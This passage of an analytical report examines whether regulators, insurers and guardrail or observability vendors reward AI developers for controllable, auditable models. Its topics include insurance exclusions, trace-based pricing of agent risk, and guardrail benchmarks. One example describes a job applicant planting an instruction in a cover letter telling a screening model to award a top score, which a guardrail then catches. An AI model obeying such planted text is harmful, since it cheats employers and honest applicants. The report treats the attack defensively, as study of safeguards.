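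A lender needs even longer, since it may take a year of repayments to learn how well a model performed. Pinning a model version also doesn't keep the whole service fixed, because a developer can change a filter around the model without changing its weights. A medical device may then stop answering a question that it used to answer. Customers in both sectors therefore need advance notice of changes to any part of the service, and enough overlap between the old and new versions to test the replacement.

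Hall Render already advises medical device makers to seek contract terms on versions, update notices and audit rights, and Innolitics tells them to negotiate version pinning "now". This advice is evidence of demand, although neither firm reports what developers agreed to or charged. Developers have a reason to resist long commitments, because keeping an old model available takes up computing power and adds to their product liability in the EU.

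A company that can't get enough notice could run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where nobody else can retire it. The company would then have to secure and maintain the model itself, but the option still limits what a frontier developer can charge for stability.

### Whether the models or the rules are changing

So far, the rules are changing more than the models. Bank regulators took generative AI out of their main validation guidance. The OCC lets validation vary with how often a model changes, and the FDA is considering whether to clear devices when it is less certain how they will behave. No bank or device regulator in these examples has required a frontier developer to train a model differently.

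The choice matters because developers would have lost sales under strict rules. If a bank must validate a model before using it, it has a reason to pay more for one it can validate. When a regulator relaxes that requirement, the bank can buy the opaque model, and the developer loses a reason to make it less opaque. But strict rules might only have led banks to keep their scorecards. MedTech Dive found something similar in medicine, where a lawyer told it that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and many companies restrict generative AI to administrative tools that the FDA doesn't regulate.

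The FDA is more likely than the bank regulators to eventually affect how models are trained, because it can keep a device off the market and has begun to describe tests that some models would pass and others fail. Covington doesn't expect this to happen quickly. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime it set policy through individual decisions, including those on the first change control plans in 2020. UpDoc's clearance could have a similar influence, because makers of later devices can cite UpDoc as the product theirs is equivalent to. Designs that don't let the language model choose the dose may therefore become common before the FDA decides how to test models that do.

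## What insurers cover, exclude and ask for

Insurers, unlike regulators, pay for the mistakes of the models they accept. If insurers thought controllable or auditable AI caused fewer losses, they could charge less to cover it, and companies would have a financial reason to buy it. So far, most insurers' policies don't mention AI, and insurers that address it exclude it more often than they cover it.

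### How a premium could reward control

Suppose a software company lets an AI agent change its customers' databases. Without safeguards, the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year on average, adds 40% for costs and profit, and charges $140,000. If the company keeps backups that the agent can't reach and has an engineer approve every deletion, the chance falls to 0.5% and the premium to $35,000. The safeguards are worth buying if they cost less than $105,000 a year.

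Besides setting the price, an insurer can turn away applicants that have no backups. It can make the engineer's approval a condition of cover and reject a claim if the company skipped it. It can also make the company pay the first part of any loss, and use claims from many customers to learn which safeguards work.

Developers gain much less from this pricing. Once the safeguards are in place, a more controllable model that lowers the annual chance of a loss from 0.5% to 0.4% saves the company only $7,000 in premium. The insurer would also need to know that the model was safer, which would take years to learn from claims alone. Even the effect of the safeguards is hard to see in a single year's claims. An insurer would expect two losses a year among 100 companies without safeguards, but would see none in about 13% of years. Among 100 companies with safeguards, it would see at least one loss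 in about 39% of years. By the time claims revealed a difference between two models, their developers would probably have replaced both.

### Three forms that remove AI from ordinary policies

Insurers wrote most standard liability policies without generative AI in mind, so a policy may cover AI losses because nothing in it excludes them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" to the "silent cyber" cover of 20 years ago, when insurers paid for hacking losses they had not priced. They responded by excluding those losses and then sold separate cyber policies. AI worries insurers partly because it can repeat one mistake many times. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system approves a run of defective products before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

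In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Carrier Management, a trade publication, published Verisk's description of each.

| Form | Part of the policy | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
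| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Only personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system or model that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. This definition is broad. If a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure the customer, CG 40 47 would probably remove the shop's cover, but CG 40 48 would leave it in place because the harm is a bodily injury.

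The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Carrier Management writes that the exclusion reportedly applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a company's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

The best evidence on uptake comes from insurers' filings with state regulators. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, the trade group for independent insurance agents, summarises an analysis by the data company Insuraviews of more than 40,000 forms filed between 1 January and 21 April. About 38% were exclusions of some kind, roughly twice as many as extended cover. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. Around 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies,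 which pay only after a company's main policy runs out. Regulators had approved over 41% and rejected less than 1%, usually because the definitions were vague or the scope was too broad.

These figures measure how far insurers have prepared to use exclusions, not how often they apply them. Big "I" explains that an insurer may file a form to keep its options open and then apply it only to risky customers. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes commercial insurers as having moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions, but Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI. Both reports can be true if a few large insurers have adopted exclusions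 before the rest.

Competition may slow the adoption of broad AI exclusions by other insurers. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". A colleague added that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has an interest in this argument because brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the practical problem is real. If an employee writes a faulty safety manual with some help from a chatbot and someone is injured, it isn't obvious whether the injury arose out of AI.

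### Whether an exclusion is a demand for safer AI

The Verisk forms seem to refuse cover outright. An insurer that wanted safer AI would specify the evidence it required, but the forms' definition doesn't distinguish a well-tested model with full logs from a carelessly built one, so a company can't regain its cover by buying a better model.

Exclusions can still increase demand for safety indirectly. Under silent cover, the software company with the database agent pays nothing extra for the risk, and its insurer bears most of the loss. An exclusion makes the company bear the expected loss of $100,000 a year itself, which gives it a reason to pay for backups and approvals. It may also decide to use less AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 proposal for an AI insurance system, cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because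 of concerns about errors and malfunctions.

The Insuraviews presenters expect insurers to split the next generation of exclusions into blanket exclusions and exclusions that restore cover for "disclosed and auditable AI use". The second kind would give companies a financial reason to make their AI use auditable. How much this affected frontier models would depend on what insurers meant by "auditable". Most would probably accept a log of what an agent did, which the deployer can usually keep itself.

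### What specialist insurers look at

Some insurers already sell cover for AI, though the law firm Fenwick finds that exclusions are more common. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018. Its aiSure product is for companies that develop AI tools, and aiSelf is for companies that use them, according to S&P Global (2023). Both cover financial losses when a model doesn't perform as expected, including when a generative model presents false information as fact. In 2023, Munich Re was working with clients to add cover for copyright infringement and discrimination.

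This kind of cover depends on measurement. If a document-reading tool's accuracy falls from 97% to 90% in the six months after the policy starts, the insurer and customer need a common test and a record of the results to agree that it has underperformed. They also need to know whether the developer changed the model in the meantime. Performance cover should therefore create demand for testing, logging and version pinning. It rewards stability more than interpretability, because the insurer and customer can establish that accuracy fell without explaining why.

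Testudo, a start-up that took part in a development programme at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, covers legal liability from generative AI. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour, based on the customer's "base model provider", use of the model and wider business. Testudo also scans American lawsuits to see where liability arises.

The first of those factors could make a premium depend on which developer a company chooses. But an insurer can't test a model for controllability within an hour of receiving an application, so it must rely on information it already has. Lawsuit records are an imperfect guide. A developer may face more suits because its model is worse or because more people use it. Many suits also concern copyright, which has little to do with whether people can steer or stop a model. Ross gives no premiums or limits, so it is unclear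 how much choosing a better developer would lower a premium, if at all.

### Standards for AI agents

A certificate could give insurers a quicker way to judge a system. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. Insurers could rely on the laboratory's tests instead of having to understand every appliance themselves. Trout and colleagues propose similar standards for AI agents, with accredited auditors. Insurers would consider an applicant's audit results when deciding whether to cover it, and reinsurers, which insure the insurers, might require some standards as a minimum.

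The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and would benefit if insurers required one. Other contributors work at insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Standards are one of eight parts of the "insurance stack" that Trout and colleagues want the industry to build by 2030. The others are:

- a shared database of incidents
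- models of catastrophes that hit many customers at once
- clearer contracts
- better assessment of applicants
- pricing
- monitoring during the policy
- investigation of claims

They think cover worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by then, but only if insurers coordinate, because some parts are public goods that no single insurer has enough reason to pay for.

Insurers usually start with small limits and expand them as claims accumulate, but AI is developing quickly. The report estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it would grow about 500-fold in three years, so three-year-old claims would involve very different agents. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend using the results of performance tests and deliberate attacks in place of claims history. This could help developers sell controllability. If a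 standard test showed that one model obeyed stop commands in 99.9% of cases and another in 99%, insurers could charge less to cover the first without waiting for accidents.

Underwriters may not yet see much need for such tests. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, but the gap suggests some insurers are accepting risks they haven't examined.

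### Pricing what an agent does

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that insurers should set prices more precisely, basing the price of each job on the customer, the task and the *trace*, a record of the actions the agent took. A model that is harmless in a test environment can cause ruinous losses in a company's payment system.

Their method first sorts an agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and making payments. It then scores each action on five things: how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an agent that only reads files creates no claim. Fixed rules then combine the trace with the customer's circumstances to estimate the expected claim. For a loss of known size *S*, the formula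 amounts to:

*L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × min(max(S − D, 0), C)*

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is how well the record ties the loss to the agent, *ρ* is the share of the loss that the customer keeps, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the limit. For example, with a 2% chance of a $600,000 loss, a $100,000 deductible, a $400,000 limit, a customer's share of 10% and a *v* of 0.9, the expected claim is $6,480. The loss exceeds the deductible by $500,000, so the limit caps the insurer's payment at $400,000 before the customer's share is subtracted.

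Under this formula, better logs can raise the premium because they let the customer prove more. If poor logs reduced *v* to 0.5, the expected claim would fall to $3,600. Better logs also make the policy worth more to the customer. An insurer that wants good records may have to require them as a condition of cover instead of relying on a discount.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs and on 1,000 real records of coding agents. They compared it with simpler approaches.

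| Test | Simpler approach | Using the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error, simulated jobs | $17,700 (one price per product) | $569 |
| Average pricing error on real records, for a financial customer type left out of the calibration | $6,080 (one price per product) | $1,890 |
| Share of real jobs reviewed to reach the same level of worst-case losses | 51.3% (panel of AI reviewers) | 18.8% |

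With one price per product, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers would then leave, and the insurer would have to raise the price for the riskier ones who stayed.

On the real records, using the trace to decide when to review or contain an agent's work, as well as to set prices, cut average losses in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. More accurate prices alone did not prevent any losses. Such controls could also make more jobs insurable. When the insurer charged heavily for worst-case losses, the controls raised the share of simulated jobs worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5%.

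The dollar figures are much weaker evidence than the direction of the results. They don't draw on any insurer's claims, and the rules calculated each loss from the same trace and customer details that the trace-based price uses, which largely guaranteed a small pricing error. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the size of the losses. The risk score was also only modestly good at identifying dangerous runs, scoring 0.637 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

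The cross-subsidy is still plausible, because an agent with access to a payment system can do more damage than one that summarises reports. This suggests that much of the variation in premiums will come from how a company uses a model. The method works only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, since an insurer can't compare the records of an agent that might do anything. A company that wanted cheap cover would narrow the agent's permissions and keep its traces, neither of which requires a new model. The study doesn't test whether a better-trained model would have lowered the price.

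### When the fault lies in the model

Some losses will come from flaws that only the developer can fix. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such risks where they can't yet insure them, and give failures of "upstream AI model providers" as an example. Three developers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect much of an insurer's business at once.

An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, expects to pay $10 million a year whether or not the losses are related. If they are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. If they all come from the same flaw in the same model, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century, which many insurers couldn't survive. It therefore makes sense for insurers to exclude shared failures, but the deployer's premium then won't reflect the part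 of the risk that depends most on training.

An insurer that pays for a developer's mistake can usually sue the developer in its customer's place. But it generally gets no more rights than the customer had, so a liability cap like the one in Anthropic's standard terms also limits what the insurer can recover. Insurers could press their customers to negotiate higher caps, which would shift more of the cost to developers, but small customers have little bargaining power.

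### How developers insure themselves

The premiums developers pay could also influence them, if they could buy enough insurance. In October 2025 Dey, reporting for Reuters on a Financial Times story, wrote that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits the company faced. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

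OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims and discussed creating a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Anthropic was partly using its own funds for settlements. Even the disputed $300 million would have covered only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. EconoFact says it is unclear how much of that sum Anthropic is paying directly.

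A year later, Anthropic described the same problem to investors in the filing for its planned stock market listing. It warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity, and that Anthropic warned that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position. The company has also made some promises to cover other parties' losses without limit, and faces rising costs for insuring its directors and officers (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

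Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it can pay for a lot itself. A company that pays its own claims has a strong reason to prevent them, up to the amount it can pay. But it loses the outside scrutiny that insurance might bring. A captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, is unlikely to refuse cover on the grounds that a model is hard to control.

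### When insurers make an industry safer

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance makes a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. It makes an industry safer only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. They have enforced private safety codes, audited companies, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Trout and colleagues add that pooled malpractice claims helped improve medical practice and sharply reduce deaths. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, and encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. For years, it was unclear what cyber insurance covered, and after the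 attacks of 11 September 2001 insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that construction stopped and aircraft stayed on the ground.

Trout argues that insurers can help more with catastrophes that hit outsiders than with small risks or harm to a product's own customers, who already push companies to be careful. Companies tend to be overconfident about such catastrophes or too small to pay for the harm. He finds that frontier developers face high up-front costs for safety research while much of the benefit goes to rivals, that the race for customers discourages spending on it, and that one company's disaster could damage the reputation of all.

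He proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would forbid pure captives. He thinks a requirement to insure against every routine harm would work less well.

A mutual could affect training more directly than any other insurance arrangement. Suppose five developers agree to share the cost of a $10 billion catastrophe equally. If one of them adopts a cheaper training method that raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the other four's combined expected losses rise by $80 million a year. They would then have a reason to pay for inspections and to charge that developer more until it changed its method. The mutual could also fund interpretability research that would benefit every member but that none would pay for alone.

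That one percentage point would be hard to measure. Unless a catastrophe occurred, a mutual with five members would have no claims to learn from and would depend on tests and expert judgment. Members would also have to let inspectors see training methods that they keep secret from one another. Trout, who works at AIUC but wrote the paper without its funding, thinks such an insurer is unlikely to form unless the law requires it. A developer that can pay ordinary claims itself has little reason to accept an insurer that might tell it how to train its models.

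## What third-party compliance and guardrail tools absorb

A company that wants cheaper insurance, or has to satisfy a regulator, can often buy safeguards from a software company other than the model's developer. Most of these products block dangerous inputs and outputs, record what an AI system did, or organise evidence for auditors. A customer that can meet its requirements this way puts less pressure on the developer to change the model.

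### One CV and three products

Suppose the CV-screening vendor from the EU AI Act example buys all three products, and one applicant's cover letter includes a sentence telling the model to award a top score.

1. *The guardrail reads the letter before the model does.* It is often a small model trained to classify text. It estimates a 93% chance that the sentence is an attempt at manipulation. The vendor has set the limit at 80%, so the software sends the letter to a recruiter. If a letter passes, the guardrail also checks the model's reply, for example for remarks about the applicant's health.
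2. *An observability tool saves a trace of the request.* *AI Trust OS* (2026) lists what a trace contains: which model ran, what triggered it, what it looked up first, whether the software removed personal data from the log, whether anything checked the output, and how long the request took and cost.
3. *A governance platform covers the whole CV tool rather than one letter.* It lists the tool in an inventory of the company's AI systems, matches it to the laws that apply, and stores test results and samples of the logs for an auditor.

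The same products can supervise an agent that emails applicants. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes software that checks every action an agent takes against the customer's rules. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is. Administrators can write the rules in plain English.

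| Product | Closest duty in the EU AI Act | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Resisting errors and attacks (Article 15) | Set the limits and deal with false alarms |
| Observability tool | Automatic logging (Article 12) | Decide what to log and investigate failures |
| Governance platform | Risk management and documentation (Articles 9 and 11) | Run the tests and write truthful answers |

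Sellers use these duties in their marketing. Future AGI's vendor blog post *Best 5 AI Guardrails for Cybersecurity AI Applications in 2026* links guardrails to Article 15 and to New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) advises buyers to choose a platform that supports the AI Act and collects "audit-ready documentation".

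### What companies spend

The most detailed public figures come from Gartner, a research company that sells advice to both makers and buyers of these products. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide spending on "securing AI".

| Segment | 2026, $ million | 2027, $ million | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
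| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Guardrails probably fall into several of these segments, and observability has no segment of its own. Governance platforms are the segment most closely tied to regulation, but they make up only a tenth of the total, and Gartner expects them to grow slightly more slowly than the overall market.

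Even that tenth is uncertain. In February, Gartner had forecast $492 million for governance in 2026, almost 80% more than its August figure. It may have defined the category differently in the two forecasts. It also attributed the growth to regulation in February, but mainly to cyberattacks in August.

Spending on AI models is growing faster than spending on securing AI. A May forecast by Gartner (2026) put model spending at $15.5 billion in 2025, $32.6 billion in 2026 and $59.2 billion in 2027. Together, the two forecasts imply that companies spent about 10 cents on securing AI for every dollar they spent on models in 2025, and will spend about 8 cents in 2027.

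None of these figures separates legal duties from other motives, such as keeping criminals out. If companies bought governance platforms only to meet legal duties, and bought nothing else for that reason, those duties would account for $275 million to $492 million of spending in 2026. The true figure could be higher, because companies also buy guardrails and logs for legal reasons, or lower, because some would keep an inventory anyway. Sales figures also exclude work by companies' own staff and the use of free software. Above all, they don't measure how much customers would have offered developers for better models if these tools hadn't existed.

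### Who is buying the toolmakers

Large security companies have bought many of the start-ups. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the research company Forrester, reports eight acquisitions in 18 months, worth over $2 billion in total. The table shows the largest of these alongside other deals with a known or reported price.

| When | Buyer | Company bought | Main product | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
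| 2024–2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for AI systems | $650 million |
| 2024–2025 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Model testing | About $500 million |
| 2024–2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | AI governance | $300–350 million |
| 2024–2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails | About $300 million |
| 2025 | Veeam | Securiti AI | Privacy and AI governance | $1.73 billion |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | Guardrails, testing and simulated attacks | $495 million |
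| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Control of agents | About $700 million |

The acquisition price for Securiti, reported in IAPP's *Recent privacy tech vendor acquisitions may signal renewed investor interest*, covers a large privacy business as well as AI governance.

These prices reflect hopes for future sales more than current sales. F5 expects Zenity to add only $20 million to its revenue this financial year, although it will own Zenity for just part of the year. Forrester expects the acquired products to become features of security software that companies already use. That would make guardrails cheaper to adopt and harder to identify in spending data.

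In January 2026 the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse, whose open-source observability tool had more than 2,000 paying customers, according to *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026) by Orrick, which was Langfuse's law firm. ClickHouse quotes a Merck executive as saying that the tool turns "black-box models into auditable, optimizable assets".

Developers are also buying toolmakers. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, and build it into its platform for business agents. OpenAI said the reporting features would help customers meet "growing governance, risk, and compliance expectations". Futurum's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* cites the firm's own finding that 78% of chief information officers name governance, compliance and data security as the top barriers to using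 AI more widely. On this reading, customers' legal worries reached a frontier developer, which responded by buying a tool that operates outside the model.

Anthropic's October deal with Opaque Systems concerned data protection. Opaque's technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the hardware keeps it protected, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*. 三村 (2026) reports in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* that Anthropic took on Opaque's team, which had also built a tool for verifying what agents do, and that the start-up is closing down.

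### How well guardrails work

Many published tests of guardrails come from companies that sell them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) mentions a comparison in which the publisher's own products came top in most categories. Waibl and colleagues sell no guardrails, and they tested 33 systems from 17 developers with support from the UK AI Security Institute.

The best systems caught more than nine in ten plainly harmful requests, and most of these systems raised few false alarms. Specialised guardrails did as well as large general-purpose models and ran about five times faster. They did much worse at detecting tricks meant to get around a model's safety training. The typical specialised product flagged about half of the harmless requests that looked like such tricks. General-purpose models raised fewer false alarms but were slower, and the closed frontier models cost at least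 ten times as much. Two specialised detectors beat every general-purpose model at detecting planted instructions like the one in the cover letter.

False alarms matter because most people aren't attacking the system. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cover letters contain a planted instruction, and a guardrail catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of honest letters. It sends recruiters 95 manipulated letters and 495 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged letters are honest.

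Guardrails also tend to do worse on material unlike their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that ten guardrail models performed much worse on prompts that didn't come from public tests, possibly because the models had seen those tests in training. The gaming company Roblox reports in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) that most guardrails did poorly on Roblox's own content rules, though the company was promoting a rival model. In *Inside AI Guardrails*, Sendín (2026) tested products on 80,000 Dutch prompts and recommends that companies run tests in their own language and field. The CV vendor therefore can't rely on a good score on public tests to show that a guardrail will protect its tool.

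### How well explanation tools work

Some tools are designed to explain a model from outside by changing its inputs and observing the output. A common method, SHAP, assigns each input a share of the change in the output. Suppose a lending model's approval score depends on two facts about an applicant, irregular income and a recent move. The score is 50 when the model is given neither fact, 40 when it is given only the irregular income, 45 when it is given only the move, and 25 when it is given both. Adding irregular income lowers the score by 10 points without the move and by 20 with it, so its share is the average, −15. The same calculation gives the move a share of −10, and the two shares add up to the full drop of 25 points.

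This takes many requests to the model. Ten facts produce 1,024 combinations, so the software usually tests only a sample. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a study of language models on financial data, explaining 250 cases took about 110,000 requests, or 440 per case. The SHAP results often disagreed with the reasons the models gave. SHAP is also imperfect, since its results depend partly on which background cases the researcher picks for comparison. But the disagreement supports Reed and colleagues' warning about models' fluent explanations.

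In medicine, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) likewise summarises earlier studies as finding that models' explanations are often plausible stories constructed after the fact. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) notes that methods such as SHAP may help a lender review a refusal but don't by themselves make the lender's explanation legally sufficient.

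Traces are more reliable as a record of events, but finding the cause of a failure in them is hard. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs, but the decisive mistake in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better. None of the trading-agent studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything an auditor would need to reconstruct a single decision.

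### Whether tools replace better models or help to sell them

If tools can make up for a model's faults, customers have less reason to pay for a better one. Suppose a company sends a model a million requests a year, and each wrong answer costs the company $10. Model A gets 1% of answers wrong and model B gets 0.2% wrong.

| Situation | Yearly loss with A | Yearly loss with B | Most the company would pay extra for B |
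|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Guardrail catches 90% of wrong answers | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Guardrail catches 50% of A's and 90% of B's | $50,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 |

In the second row, the guardrail removes nine-tenths of the reason to buy B. Many such tools are available. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people are using it, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, although its reliability varies greatly.

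But the first row assumes that the company knows B is better. Without records it might not know, and would then pay nothing extra. A guardrail's log would show 9,000 blocked answers from A and 1,800 from B, so the company would know to pay up to $8,000 more for B. If staff also had to deal with each blocked answer at a cost of $1, B would be worth $15,200 more than A. A guardrail can therefore reduce the value of a better model and still help the model's developer sell it.

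Some products already make this comparison. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that Fiddler can try different models and settings to find the combination that makes an agent least risky. If many customers chose models this way, a developer would lose sales when its model did badly. Customers have less reason to trust comparisons from a tool that one developer owns, so OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo could weaken this effect, although OpenAI has promised to continue the open-source version.

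The third row of the table reflects a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The company attributes the low rate of false alarms from output filters largely to the models' own training, and warns that filters may miss harmful content when that training is inadequate. It sells guardrails, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much they depend on the model.

Third-party tools mostly replace a model developer's own work on logging, access limits and paperwork, because the law accepts the tools and a better model would add little. They are weaker substitutes for robustness, because guardrails make many mistakes on unfamiliar or deceptive inputs. Measurements of robustness are therefore the most likely to reward developers for better training, but only if enough customers switch models because of the results.

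### What only the developer can supply

An outside tool can record all of a closed model's inputs and outputs, but it can't examine the weights. Any written reasoning in that record is still only the model's own account, which Ren and colleagues rank as the weakest kind of evidence, below independent records and tests.

Like the makers of CV tools and medical devices, users of these products rely on the developer to tell them which model is running. Ren and colleagues note that an unchanged model may decide differently on identical inputs, so the effects of a small update are hard to distinguish from random variation. Version pinning solves this only if the developer keeps its promise not to change the pinned model, or provides some way to verify that it hasn't changed.

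Companies can get some controllability from third-party tools. CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. It works on agents that the customer's security software can reach, but an administrator has to notice the problem first, and it doesn't make the model itself more likely to accept correction. Waibl and colleagues matched their guardrail tests to the risks in the EU's Code of Practice but left out loss of control because they considered it inapplicable to guardrails.

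## How large the demand is beside developers' other revenue

Outside tools can't do all the work of making AI auditable and robust, and only the developer can do the rest. A developer that cares about profit will do that work if customers and courts make it worth more than it costs. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of whether they do. The company published them in October 2026 in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results a week later.

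### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | About −$1.7 billion |
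| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$567 million |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue is about $68 billion.

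Research spending is harder to estimate. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.15 billion on staff in the first half of the year, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. But Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that the computing figure covers serving customers as well as training new models, so it is an upper limit on spending on research computing.

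More than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million each with Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million. A bank that spends $10 million a year accounts for about $1 of every $6,800 in Anthropic's revenue. It may be able to negotiate its contract, but its spending alone can't justify a change in how Anthropic trains its models.

Many customers also buy Anthropic's models through cloud companies. Lorica reports that the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. A bank that wants better logs may ask its cloud company first, and the cloud company can often add them without Anthropic's help.

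### The legal risks Anthropic disclosed

According to Franzen, Anthropic told investors that it doesn't know whether contractual limits on liability will hold up when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. If the limits don't hold, a bank could recover more than a year's fees from Anthropic for its losses. Anthropic also warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with autonomous systems. Human review is a cheap substitute for controllable models, so if it falls behind, demand for those models could grow as agents take on more work.

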